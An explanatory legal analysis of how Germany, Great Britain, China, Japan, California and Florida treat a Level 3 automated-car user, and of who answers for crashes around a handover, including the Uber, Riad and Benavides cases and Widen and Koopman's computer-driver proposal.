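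A passenger can be guilty of a serious offence. Caroline Meeking pulled the handbrake during a row with her husband while he was driving at about 60 mph (Police Professional, *Criminal Law Week*, 2013). LCCSA's *R v Caroline Meeking* (2012) records the ruling that this was a dangerous interference with the vehicle, which the prosecution could rely on in a manslaughter case. The judges could hold her responsible for pulling the handbrake without calling her the driver. Similarly, if the commuter makes things worse by wrenching the wheel, people can ask whether she was at fault for that movement without assuming that she controlled everything the car did from then on.

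American statutes often use a wider phrase. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *Backseat Driving* that California's vehicle code refers to a person who "drives or is in actual physical control" of a vehicle, and that the 1949 Geneva Convention defines a driver in similar terms. The word "or" suggests that a person can have physical control of a car without driving it.

This phrase may seem to fit the commuter because she is in the driver's seat with a working wheel in front of her. Lawmakers can also assign the role of driver by decree. Smith describes a draft Nevada regulation that treated whoever switched on the automation as the driver under traffic law, even if that person was not in the car. Such a rule may be a convenient way to decide who gets the ticket, but it doesn't establish what that person could see or do.

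### Isn't the power to override a veto?

Someone who believes a Level 3 driver has control could accept nearly all of this and still object. A president has some control over legislation even though other people write the bills. Similarly, the commuter has a form of control because she can overrule the software whenever she likes, which gives her the final say.

This view has some legal support. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, a 2016 amendment treats an assistance system as compatible with this requirement if the driver can override it or switch it off. But accepting a type of vehicle on that basis does not imply that every driver could use the override in every emergency. The two commissions also call the treaty's threshold for being a driver "quite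 low".

A veto needs information and time. Presidents can read a bill and have days to decide whether to veto it. If a president had to accept or reject an unread bill within two seconds, few people would hold the president responsible for its contents. The Level 3 user's veto is often closer to that hurried decision, because the system doesn't announce each manoeuvre and she has no duty to watch for them.

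To give someone control, a veto also has to lead to an acceptable outcome. When a president vetoes a bill, the old law stays in force, but the commuter has no such fallback at 130 km/h. If she rejects the software's path, she must immediately choose another, and to do that she needs to know what is in the lanes around her.

In a queue that is barely moving, a driver who looks up and sees a person in front of the car has real control over whether the car hits them, because she can override the system, provided there is still room to stop. At 10 km/h, the car stops in little more than half a metre if she brakes hard. Stopping is rarely dangerous at that speed in a queue, and she doesn't need to know what is in the next lane to do it.

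SAE International describes a veto of this kind for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Passengers may have an emergency lever that makes the system stop the car, on the shoulder if there is one and otherwise in its path. The passenger decides that the car should stop and the system works out how, so she has some control without being a driver. The veto works because she can use it without taking over the steering.

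The objection is also right about some slower decisions. The commuter can refuse to switch the system on in weather that worries her, and she can switch it off after it has behaved oddly twice in one morning. She has the information and time to make these decisions, and driving the car herself is a good alternative. She therefore has real control over whether the system drives, even when she has none over what it does in a particular second.

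Whether her veto gives her control can change several times during one journey. While she is reading at 130 km/h, it may give her almost none in a sudden emergency. But suppose the queue is crawling, and she happens to look up and see the car rolling towards a paramedic kneeling beside the wreck. She has time to brake, so if she goes back to her book, she can't say that the software left her no choice.

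## What the law now requires of a Level 3 user

Several legislatures have written rules for Level 3 users, rather than leaving courts to decide whether a user was driving by looking to cases about passengers who seized the wheel. The rules cover whether the user is still the driver, what she may do while the system drives, when she must take over, and what happens if she doesn't. Germany, Great Britain and Japan all accept that she may stop watching the road, but they differ over what should prompt her to look up again. Some of the most detailed rules are not yet in force.

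### The treaty that requires a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic binds most European countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and says that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". It also tells drivers to minimise any activity other than driving. Article 13 requires a driver to be in a position to perform every manoeuvre the situation calls for. Taken literally, these rules leave little room for a driver to read a book at the wheel.

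According to a research paper for the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, automated driving from Level 3 upwards was considered unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, until a few years ago because it lets the driver attend to something else. An amendment that took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016 removed part of this obstacle. It allows systems that a driver can override or switch off and, as the German patent office (DPMA) explains, systems that meet the relevant UN technical rules.

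The amendment covers the duty to control the vehicle but not the instruction to minimise other activities, which is the rule the commuter most obviously breaks. The UN forum responsible for the convention has since accepted that a driver may do other things while a system drives, on two conditions. The activity must not prevent her from responding to a demand to take over, which rules out sleeping, and it must be consistent with the system's intended use. Reading a paperback would probably meet both conditions.

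Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement of a driver as "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with the domestic law on its operation. A country can therefore decide, without breaching that requirement, that nobody in the car is driving. The article has this effect only in a country whose law the system satisfies. If the commuter crosses into a neighbouring state with the system still on, the law there may treat her as the driver and require her to watch the road, even if she could lawfully look away before the border.

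The Vienna Convention allows countries to differ on what a Level 3 user must do. The wider UN regulation on automated driving, which governments received this year and can still object to, will not settle the question either. Like Regulation 157, it covers what a vehicle must do to be approved, while national law sets the duties of the person inside. Japan and the United States belong to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, and China has not ratified the Vienna Convention.

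### Germany: a driver who may turn away

Section 1a(4) of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, provides that a person who activates the automated function and uses it to control the vehicle is also a driver, even though she is not steering by hand. Under SAE International's scheme, the commuter stops being a driver when she presses the button, but under German law she remains one until she leaves the car to someone else.

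Section 1b then allows this driver, unlike others, to turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car while the system drives. She must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that she can at any time meet her duty to take over. This is very close to what SAE International calls receptivity. The statute doesn't list permitted activities, so whether she may read, film or eat depends on whether she could still respond.

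Under section 1b(2), the driver must take over *unverzüglich*, usually translated as "immediately", when the system issues a takeover request. She must do the same when she recognises, or "owing to obvious circumstances" should recognise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold (the quoted phrase is the law firm Gleiss Lutz's translation).

That translation is a little too strict. According to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the word means without culpable delay, and whether a driver complied has to be judged case by case. A user who spends four seconds checking her mirrors before she steers has delayed, but it would be odd to call the delay culpable when steering without looking might have killed somebody. The German duty is therefore more forgiving than a fixed deadline for someone facing a confusing scene, but it is also less predictable, because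 she learns whether she was quick enough only after a court reviews her case.

The Act also makes demands on the car. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the parliament's research service, lists what a Level 3 system must be able to do before Germany will admit it to the road:

- steer, set the speed and obey the traffic rules;
- let the driver override it or switch it off at any time;
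- recognise when a human needs to drive, and tell her with enough time in reserve;
- point out when she is using it in a way that conflicts with the system description.

The law thus expects the system to notice its own limits first. The "obvious circumstances" duty matters mainly when that has failed.

### How obvious is obvious?

The second trigger is the hardest part of the German rule to apply, because it requires a driver who may lawfully look away to notice something without being told.

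The wording of Section 1b suggests a duty narrower than monitoring. It requires the driver to be ready to perceive, and she is responsible only for noticing what is obvious, so she should be compared to someone who is awake and doing something else, rather than someone watching the road. Gleiss Lutz classes the duty among the "duties to monitor the vehicle", but that reading would make the permission to turn away nearly useless, since nobody can monitor a car and read at the same time. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste's own summary says that she must take over when she recognises, or must recognise, that the conditions have lapsed. It leaves out the word "obvious", which makes the duty seem much wider than it is.

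The need to take over is sometimes obvious. A motorway function may not be used on a country road, an example the research service takes from the papers behind the 2017 law. If the commuter feels the car go round a roundabout while it is still driving itself, she should not need an alarm. The same applies if a tyre bursts, or if the car has braked hard three times with the road ahead empty and the drivers behind are sounding their horns. She can hear or feel all of these wherever she is looking.

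Other cases are much harder. Suppose that light snow starts to fall while she reads, and the system is not designed for snow. After a minute the road is white. Anyone who glanced up would see it, but she has no duty to glance up at any particular interval. One could argue that a person who remains ready to perceive would notice the light change or the wipers start. One could also argue that the maker should have built a system that detects snow, since the Act requires the system to recognise when a human has to drive. Both arguments seem sound, and both the maker and the driver may be at fault. But if "should recognise" covers everything a watchful driver would have seen, she loses the right that the previous subsection gave her.

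A German court that followed the wording of the law would probably excuse the commuter for missing a slight pull from the faulty brake calliper in SAE International's example, but not for missing a violent pull.

A driver who fails to take over breaks her duty under section 1b and is still legally the driver. In a damages claim, German law therefore presumes that she was at fault unless she proves that she took proper care.

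### New words for the same German duty

Sections 1a and 1b have applied since 21 June 2017. They originally referred to "highly or fully automated" driving functions, terms from an older German scale that are now misleading, because "fully automated" sounds like a car that needs no driver. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste say the two sections cover only Level 3, while the Bundestag paper on turning away applies the phrase to Levels 3 and 4. The first reading fits the present Act better, because Level 4 cars have had their own sections, 1d to 1l, since 2021.

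In January the German federal government introduced a bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in both sections. The Deutscher Bundestag passed it on 26 March, with amendments that did not affect these changes, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented on 8 May. A later government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), cites the Road Traffic Act as last amended by a law of 12 May, which is very probably this one. The reform changes only the name of the function and leaves the driver's right to turn away and her two duties to take over as they were.

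### Great Britain: in position to control, but not controlling

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself becomes a "user-in-charge" and is not legally responsible for how it drives.

The Act uses a two-part self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. The vehicle must be designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it "travel autonomously", and it must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". The assessment depends on the places and circumstances the feature is meant for, so a car might pass for motorway jams but fail for city streets. Koopman complained that the SAE standard lets a maker assign the human role by declaring its intention. The British test also requires capability, which the government assesses.

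Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment rather than an individual is controlling it, and if no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A Level 2 car does not meet this test, because its safety depends on such monitoring. Whether a Level 3 car meets it depends on the word "immediate". A user who can take ten seconds to put her book down is not intervening immediately, so a system can qualify if it copes safely with that delay and with her never responding at all. Regardless of what its maker calls it, a system that needs her to catch its mistakes cannot qualify.

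39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that authorisation must identify the self-driving feature, state whether it needs a user-in-charge, say how it is engaged and disengaged, and specify the locations and circumstances it is approved for. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* adds that each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation responsible for the way the vehicle drives when the user is not.

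Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a user-in-charge as an individual who is in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it, but is not controlling it, while the feature is engaged. A commuter reading a book in the driver's seat, with a working steering wheel in front of her, fits this definition. Under the Act, being in that position is not a reason to blame her for the car's movement.

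### The immunity, second by second

Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven" if she had that role at the time of the act. For example, she commits no offence if the car runs a red light while she is reading.

The immunity covers little beyond the way the car is driven, which under section 47(4) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* includes its signals and lighting but not the condition or qualifications of the driver. The commuter can therefore still commit the usual offences if she is drunk or has no licence. The general rule, given in the heading of section 49, is "User-in-charge otherwise liable as driver", so she keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

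The Act also covers the moment after a handover. Suppose the system approaches a junction too fast and prompts the commuter to take over. She does, and half a second later the car crosses the stop line. She is no longer the user-in-charge, so the ordinary immunity has ended. Section 47(3) can still protect her if the offence results from what happened while she was the user-in-charge and does not also result from her own later conduct falling below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Those circumstances include having just looked up from a book, at the wheel of a car that was already going too fast.

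If she ignores the demand, however, she loses her immunity at the end of the transition period, the time the car allows her to take over. This is the main exception to the immunity for a Level 3 user under section 48. If the period is ten seconds, for example, she is still immune at eight seconds with the book in her lap, but not at twelve. If the car is obstructing a motorway lane by then, she can be held liable for it as a driver would be. The Act still requires the vehicle to respond safely if she doesn't take over, so her liability doesn't replace a working fallback.

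Users also need to know whether their car is authorised, and an authorisation can change. If a person used a vehicle in reliance on an authorisation that has since been varied, suspended or withdrawn, section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the immunity as if the change had not happened. A driver who set out in an authorised car should not become criminally liable because of an official decision made that morning.

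### Why the Law Commissions drew a line at the alarm

The scheme comes from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed the user-in-charge in their 2018 consultation and refined it in a final report in January 2022. They started from the premise that people are poor at passively monitoring a machine, for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave. If the law allows someone to stop watching and she is then prosecuted for what she failed to see, she is being held to a standard that the law already accepts she cannot meet. The commissions therefore wanted a clear boundary between a person who is driving, however much assistance she has, and a system whose driving is the responsibility of an organisation that understands it.

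The commissions also considered whether a user should have to respond to events other than an alarm, as SAE International expects her to when a tyre bursts. They concluded that safety should not depend on her doing so. She might notice the event and might well do something useful, but a system that needs her to notice is not driving itself. The Act therefore has no equivalent of the German duty about obvious circumstances, and relies on a transition demand to put the user on notice.

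The British approach gives the commuter more certainty than the German one. Its weakness appears in the rare case where the system fails without alerting her but everybody nearby can tell. If other drivers are frantically pointing at her car, German law gives an awake, healthy adult a reason to put her book down. British law relies on her common sense and her wish to stay alive. That may be enough, since a user is unlikely to keep reading only because she is legally immune.

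### How much of the British Act is in force?

The legal role of user-in-charge has mostly not taken effect. The Act received royal assent in May 2024, and official copies from that August mark sections 46 and 51 as not yet in force. Legislation.gov.uk's page on changes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists the Act as containing "prospective" provisions, meaning ones that have never come into force or have no fixed start date. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services before then. A driver in Britain may therefore not yet have the user-in-charge's immunity.

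The Highway Code, the official guide for road users, has had a passage on self-driving vehicles since July 2022. While a vehicle on the government's list is driving itself, its users may turn their attention away from the road and watch the built-in screen. They must stay in the driver's seat and must not become so distracted that they cannot take over when prompted. They may watch a film on the built-in screen but not on a handheld phone, because the car can switch off its own screen when they need to take over. The passage does not cover Level 2 cars, even those that allow hands-off driving.

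Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle "without driver or licensed oversight". The obvious way to commit this offence is to move to the back seat of a car that needs a user-in-charge, which leaves nobody in position to take over.

### China: rules for the car, and a traffic law still in draft

China has written detailed requirements for Level 3 cars before settling the duties of their users. Its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. From then on, a Level 3 car will have to monitor whether its user can take over.

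Reports give different but compatible dates for the release of China's first mandatory standard for L3 and L4 automated driving. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, dates publication to 30 July. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, report that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology unveiled it on 4 August. The standard replaces a voluntary 2024 version that covered much the same subject. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but does not cover automatic parking.

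TechNode lists human-machine interaction and notices to users among the subjects of the final text of China's mandatory standard. Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the standard as requiring carmakers to build complete safety systems before they put these vehicles on the road. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents it as a standard for vehicle categories, approved by product regulators. These requirements bind companies. If a user's eyes close, the standard requires the car to detect this, but it does not itself make the user a driver, forbid her to sleep or set a penalty.

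Those questions fall under traffic law. A draft revision of China's national Road Traffic Safety Law was reported in August 2026, but a draft creates no duties and can change before it passes. An earlier draft, which the Ministry of Public Security released for comment in 2021, would have required the person in the driver's seat to monitor the vehicle and its surroundings and be ready to take over at any time. The monitoring requirement would have made users supervise a Level 3 car, which Level 3 is meant to make unnecessary.

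Shenzhen's local regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, requires the driver of a Level 3 car to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and take over at once if the car asks or is no longer fit to drive itself. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the police deal with the driver. A car that its engineers class as Level 3 could therefore still legally require supervision in Shenzhen.

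### May a Chinese user let go of the wheel?

This background helps to reconcile S&P Global's report of a ban on hands-free driving with the BAIC engineer's statement that drivers may let go.

China's general traffic regulations forbid drivers to hold a phone to their ear, watch television or do anything else that hinders safe driving. They mention letting go only of motorcycle handlebars, so the ban on hands-free driving in a car depends on the catch-all phrase about hindering safe driving. The police can easily apply that phrase to a driver whose Level 2 system needs supervision. S&P Global's statement is a fair description of that situation, and of nearly every car on Chinese roads.

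In the two approved models, letting go of the wheel does not hinder driving while the car is steering. The ministry's approval is conditional and covers a particular system on particular roads, and on those roads the system performs the whole driving task. Liu Fawang's statement that the driver need not monitor the road continuously supports this view, since it would be odd to let the driver look away but require her to hold the wheel.

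The best reading of the law is that drivers may take their hands off the wheel only while an approved Level 3 system is driving on its approved route. For now, this concerns only the organisations that run the pilot cars. A buyer who sees the BAIC demonstration and tries the same thing in her own Level 2 car would be breaking the law and might be killed.

### Japan, California and Florida

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act, effective April 2020, in time for Honda's Level 3 car. Its approach resembles Germany's. The Act treats using the automated system as driving, so the user remains the driver. She may hold a phone and watch a screen, which the law otherwise forbids, as long as the car is in proper condition, the system is within its conditions of use, and she can immediately notice when either stops being true and reliably operate the car herself.

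The last proviso is demanding because Japanese law requires the driver to be able to recognise when the permitted conditions end. In practice, she will nearly always know because the car alerts her. If she keeps the system on outside those conditions, she commits a violation. Japan is less strict than Britain about what the user may hold in her hand, but stricter in treating her as the driver throughout, with a continuing general duty to drive safely.

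American traffic law is mostly state law and varies between states. In California, where drivers could use Drive Pilot, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever caused the technology to engage. The commuter would therefore be the operator throughout her journey. Under the same section, the car must alert the operator if the technology fails, and either require her to take control or be capable of stopping completely if she does not or cannot. It must also let her take over by using the wheel, the brake or the accelerator.

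Florida's statute deems the automated driving system the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. It also exempts the human from the bans on texting and watching video. A car that is not fully autonomous must still be able to prompt a licensed human to take over after a failure, and to reach a minimal risk condition if the human does not respond. Drive Pilot never worked on Florida's roads, so this permissive rule has had little practical effect on Level 3 use.

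A commuter reading a book in the same car would be the operator in Sacramento and something like a passenger in Miami. California's definition depends on which seat she is in, and Florida's depends on whether the automated driving system is on. A police officer can easily check either one at the roadside, which is an advantage, but neither definition was designed to measure control.

### The four questions compared

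Whether a law calls the user a "driver" is a poor guide to what she may do. German law uses the term and lets her read, while Shenzhen's rules use it and require her to watch the road. British law does not treat her as the driver for the car's movements, but it can hold her liable as a driver two seconds after a deadline for taking over, even if she slept through it. It is more useful to check what obliges her to act under the statute, and in particular whether she has to notice anything for herself.

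| | Is the user still the driver? | What may she do? | When must she take over? | What if she does not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** (in force) | Yes | Turn away from the traffic, if she stays ready to perceive | On request, or when obvious circumstances show that proper use has ended | She breaches her duty and still answers as the driver |
| **Great Britain** (Act passed, full scheme planned for 2027) | Not for the way the car drives, but otherwise yes | Stop monitoring; under the Highway Code, watch the built-in screen but not hold a phone | By the end of the period set by a transition demand | She loses the immunity, and the car must still cope safely |
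| **China, pilot roads** (conditional approvals) | National law not settled | Take her hands off the wheel and look away briefly | On request | The car falls back on its own safety functions; national traffic law is in draft |
| **Shenzhen** (local regulation in force) | Yes | Let the system drive, while monitoring the car and the road | On request, or when the car is unfit to drive itself | The police deal with her as the driver |
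| **Japan** (in force) | Yes | Use a phone or watch a screen, if she can take over reliably | When the conditions of use end | She may commit a violation and still owes a duty to drive safely |
| **California** (in force) | Yes, as "operator" | In Drive Pilot, play games or watch videos on the car's display | When the system alerts her to a failure | The car must be able to stop completely |
| **Florida** (in force) | No, the system is the operator | Text or watch video | When the system alerts her to a failure | The car must reach a minimal risk condition |

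## Who answers for a crash around a handover

Who answers for a crash depends on the kind of legal case as well as on when the commuter had to take over. In a criminal case, the state has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed an offence. In a negligence claim, an injured person seeks compensation. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), that person usually has to prove harm, a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link between the breach and the harm. In a product liability claim, the injured person sues the maker over a defect, such as a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. One crash can lead to all three kinds of case, with different results. A user may have committed no crime and still owe compensation, and a maker may have to pay for a defect even though the user was also careless.

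### What courts have done so far

Rafaela Vasquez was the test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a Los Angeles freeway, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

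William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman discuss both prosecutions in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*. In each case, automation was steering, braking and setting the speed, and prosecutors argued that the human was still ultimately responsible for safety. Widen and Koopman say this argument fits the limited case law. They object that the decisions to prosecute ignored automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, though complacency may have helped keep both drivers out of jail.

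The civil case *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

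In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) argues that American product liability law already allows shared responsibility of this kind. Carmakers say that a driver who has to supervise the automation is fully responsible when it fails. Robertson replies that they have worked hard to win the public's trust in automation, so they may share responsibility when that trust is misplaced. The argument should be stronger at Level 3, where the carmaker has explicitly told the user that she may look away.

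None of these cases involved a production Level 3 system. Autopilot is Level 2. Uber described its car as Level 4, but it was a prototype with a test driver whose job was to watch the road. Some commentators use the term "Level 3" more loosely. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Car Makers Take a Dangerous Turn* calls Tesla's Full Self-Driving "really a Level 3 system", although Tesla requires its drivers to pay attention throughout.

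No court appears to have ruled yet on a crash in a production Level 3 car. Few people have owned one, so courts have had few opportunities. Lawyers predicting how a court would treat the commuter therefore have to argue by analogy, and the analogy is weak because all three drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

### Is the maker liable whenever Level 3 is engaged?

Many people believe the maker is liable for any crash that happens while a Level 3 system is on. CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Will Be Legally Responsible While Drive Pilot System Is Engaged* (2022) stated that after a collision "Mercedes will assume all legal liability", though it then hedged the claim.

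Mercedes promised only to accept blame if a fault in Drive Pilot caused the accident (Hope, 2022, *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System*). The promise did not cover a driver who failed in their duty of care, according to Autovista24's *Mercedes-Benz to accept collision liability for autonomous-car technology faults* (2022), which cites the British research centre Thatcham. It may therefore not help a driver who ignores a request to intervene, or one whose car is hit from behind by a lorry.

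Hope calls Mercedes the first carmaker to make such a commitment. But Volvo's chief executive said in October 2015 that Volvo would "accept full liability" whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though it had no car with such a mode on sale at the time.

By contrast, the *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), prepared for a congressional hearing that July, describes a company, possibly the same one, that was telling customers in the United States they could play video games on the dashboard but would not commit to being responsible if the car crashed while they played. Koopman did not name the company, but the description fits Drive Pilot, which was about to go on sale there.

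Even an unconditional promise would mainly concern money. Widen and Koopman point out in JURIST that a maker's design intent does not necessarily determine who is criminally liable, and neither does a press release or an owner's manual. An American court could hold a Level 3 user responsible for a failure of the automation, as the courts did in Arizona and California. An early commentary from Stanford CIS (2015) qualifies its statement that the Level 3 driver need not monitor the road with the phrase "as a technical matter". In a state with no statute on this question, the commuter could follow the manual exactly and still face charges.

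National rules such as the British immunity reduce this risk for users, but they leave open whether anyone at the company should face charges instead. Widen and Koopman give the example of a car that runs a red light and kills someone without prompting its user to take over. *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (Gless and Ligeti, 2023) found that the EU's proposals covered civil liability and AI regulation but not yet criminal liability.

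Someone other than the maker may be the first to pay the victim. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can limit or refuse payment if an unauthorised modification or a missed software update led to the accident, and can try to recover its money from whoever was responsible. The Act also denies the person in charge compensation for her own injuries if the accident happened wholly because she negligently let the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. In Germany, the car's keeper, often its owner, is liable to the victim even without being at fault.

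The common claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. It is closest to the truth when the system caused the crash and the user did everything the carmaker asked. Even then, an insurer may pay the victim and then have to decide whether suing the carmaker is worth the cost.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. As AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* summarises her definition, the operator of a complex automated system bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. The operator often had the least real control over what went wrong.

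In the Uber crash, the company had left the operator without emergency braking or an alert, yet the state prosecuted only her. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* notes that crash investigators found several reasons the handover failed. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Green argues that the Board applied the distinction between probable cause and contributing factors inconsistently, and that the wording itself implies blame.

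Experimental evidence also suggests that people judge humans and machines differently. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people judged imaginary crashes in which a main driver chose a path and a secondary driver could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one crash, the main driver stays safely in lane, but the secondary driver overrides that decision and kills a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing control both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

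Jurors might react differently to a written story than to weeks of evidence, and the jury in *Benavides* did assign a third of the fault to the company. But the finding is worrying for Level 3, because many crashes around a handover will involve mistakes by both the system and the user. For example, the system may warn the user late, and the user may then respond badly.

A person in the moral crumple zone can still be at fault, and Uber's and Tesla's mistakes do not excuse those of Vasquez and McGee. Investigators concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone when her job was to watch the road. McGee had his foot on the accelerator while he was reaching for a phone.

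Elish's idea is compatible with this. Her point is that the inquiry should not end once the user is found at fault, and it is most useful when the user did only what the design invited. That is true of a commuter who reads until the alarm sounds, but not of one who hears the alarm and decides to finish the chapter.

Some proposed rules would make the problem worse. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes the legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney's suggestion that liability should depend on the occupant's capacity and alertness. The maker would automatically be liable if the occupant were disabled, while an occupant who appeared attentive would keep sole liability even with the system in full control. Expecting more of people who can do more makes some sense. But under this rule, the commuter would take on liability by putting her book down and glancing at the road, and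 the law should not discourage her from doing that.

Companies can avoid the problem by never giving anyone the fallback role. Waymo and Cruise refused to develop Level 3 cars because of the risks, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

### A computer driver with a human standard of care

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose a way of dividing responsibility that starts with how the car drove. They ask legislatures to create a legal category of "computer driver", which is a legal fiction because computers cannot own money or go to court. The manufacturer would answer for the computer driver's negligence.

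Koopman's congressional testimony defines a computer driver as a computer that exerts sustained control of the steering, and probably of other things such as speed. This definition would cover Level 2 systems that steer and any system at Level 3 or above, but not adaptive cruise control on its own.

The test of negligence is whether the computer drove at least as carefully as an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver rather than an average one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

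Suppose a Level 3 car scrapes a parked car and does €3,000 of damage. In a product liability claim, the parked car's owner might need to pay an expert far more than €3,000 to find a defect in the software. In a negligence claim against the computer driver, she would only have to show that a careful person would not have hit her car. Koopman wants to keep product liability in its usual role but not make it the only remedy for everyday driving mistakes.

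The proposal also fits the American system, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If the law counted the driving system only as equipment, the states could lose much of their authority over how cars are driven on their roads, and calling the system a driver avoids this.

Carmakers might object to losing lawsuits over individual crashes even if their automated cars were safer than humans overall. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) respond by imagining a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone this way would still have to answer for it, even after 30 years of careful driving, and it is hard to see why a company should be treated more leniently.

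The standard also limits the maker's liability. Under *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), a car that does as much to reduce the risk as a reasonable driver would creates no liability for its driving, even if someone is hurt. If a child runs out from behind a van too late for any careful person to stop, the maker is not negligent if the car cannot stop either.

### When responsibility passes to the human

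Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, replace the SAE levels with four operating modes:

- In conventional mode, a human drives and has the ordinary duty of care.
- In supervisory mode, a computer driver steers but relies on a human for part of the safety of the trip.
- In autonomous mode, a computer driver does not need a human.
- In testing mode, a company is trying out a system on the road, as Uber was in Arizona.

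Level 2 and Level 3 both seem to belong in supervisory mode, because in both a computer steers but relies on a person. "Supervisory" is therefore broader here than "supervise" is in SAE's scheme. This mode is the "awkward middle" in the paper's title, where responsibility can move back and forth during a trip.

Koopman summarized the transfer rules for AutoVision News. The computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering. The duty can return to the human if the computer requests a transfer or if the human ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system. In both cases, the human has a "10-second safe harbor" to regain control before the duty passes back.

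Widen and Koopman (2024) put this into a draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*. For a specified part of the takeover period, the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law, so a jury would not consider whether she should have been quicker. The rule also affects whether she can recover compensation for her own injuries. A few American states still bar recovery by anyone who was even slightly to blame, so a finding there that the commuter was 5% at fault for fumbling with her book could defeat her whole claim.

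Two further rules protect other people from a user who abuses this immunity. The car must have effective driver monitoring, and the user must intervene when she can reasonably be expected to know that she should. A commuter in slow traffic who looks up and sees the car rolling towards a paramedic therefore has to brake, even though no alarm has sounded.

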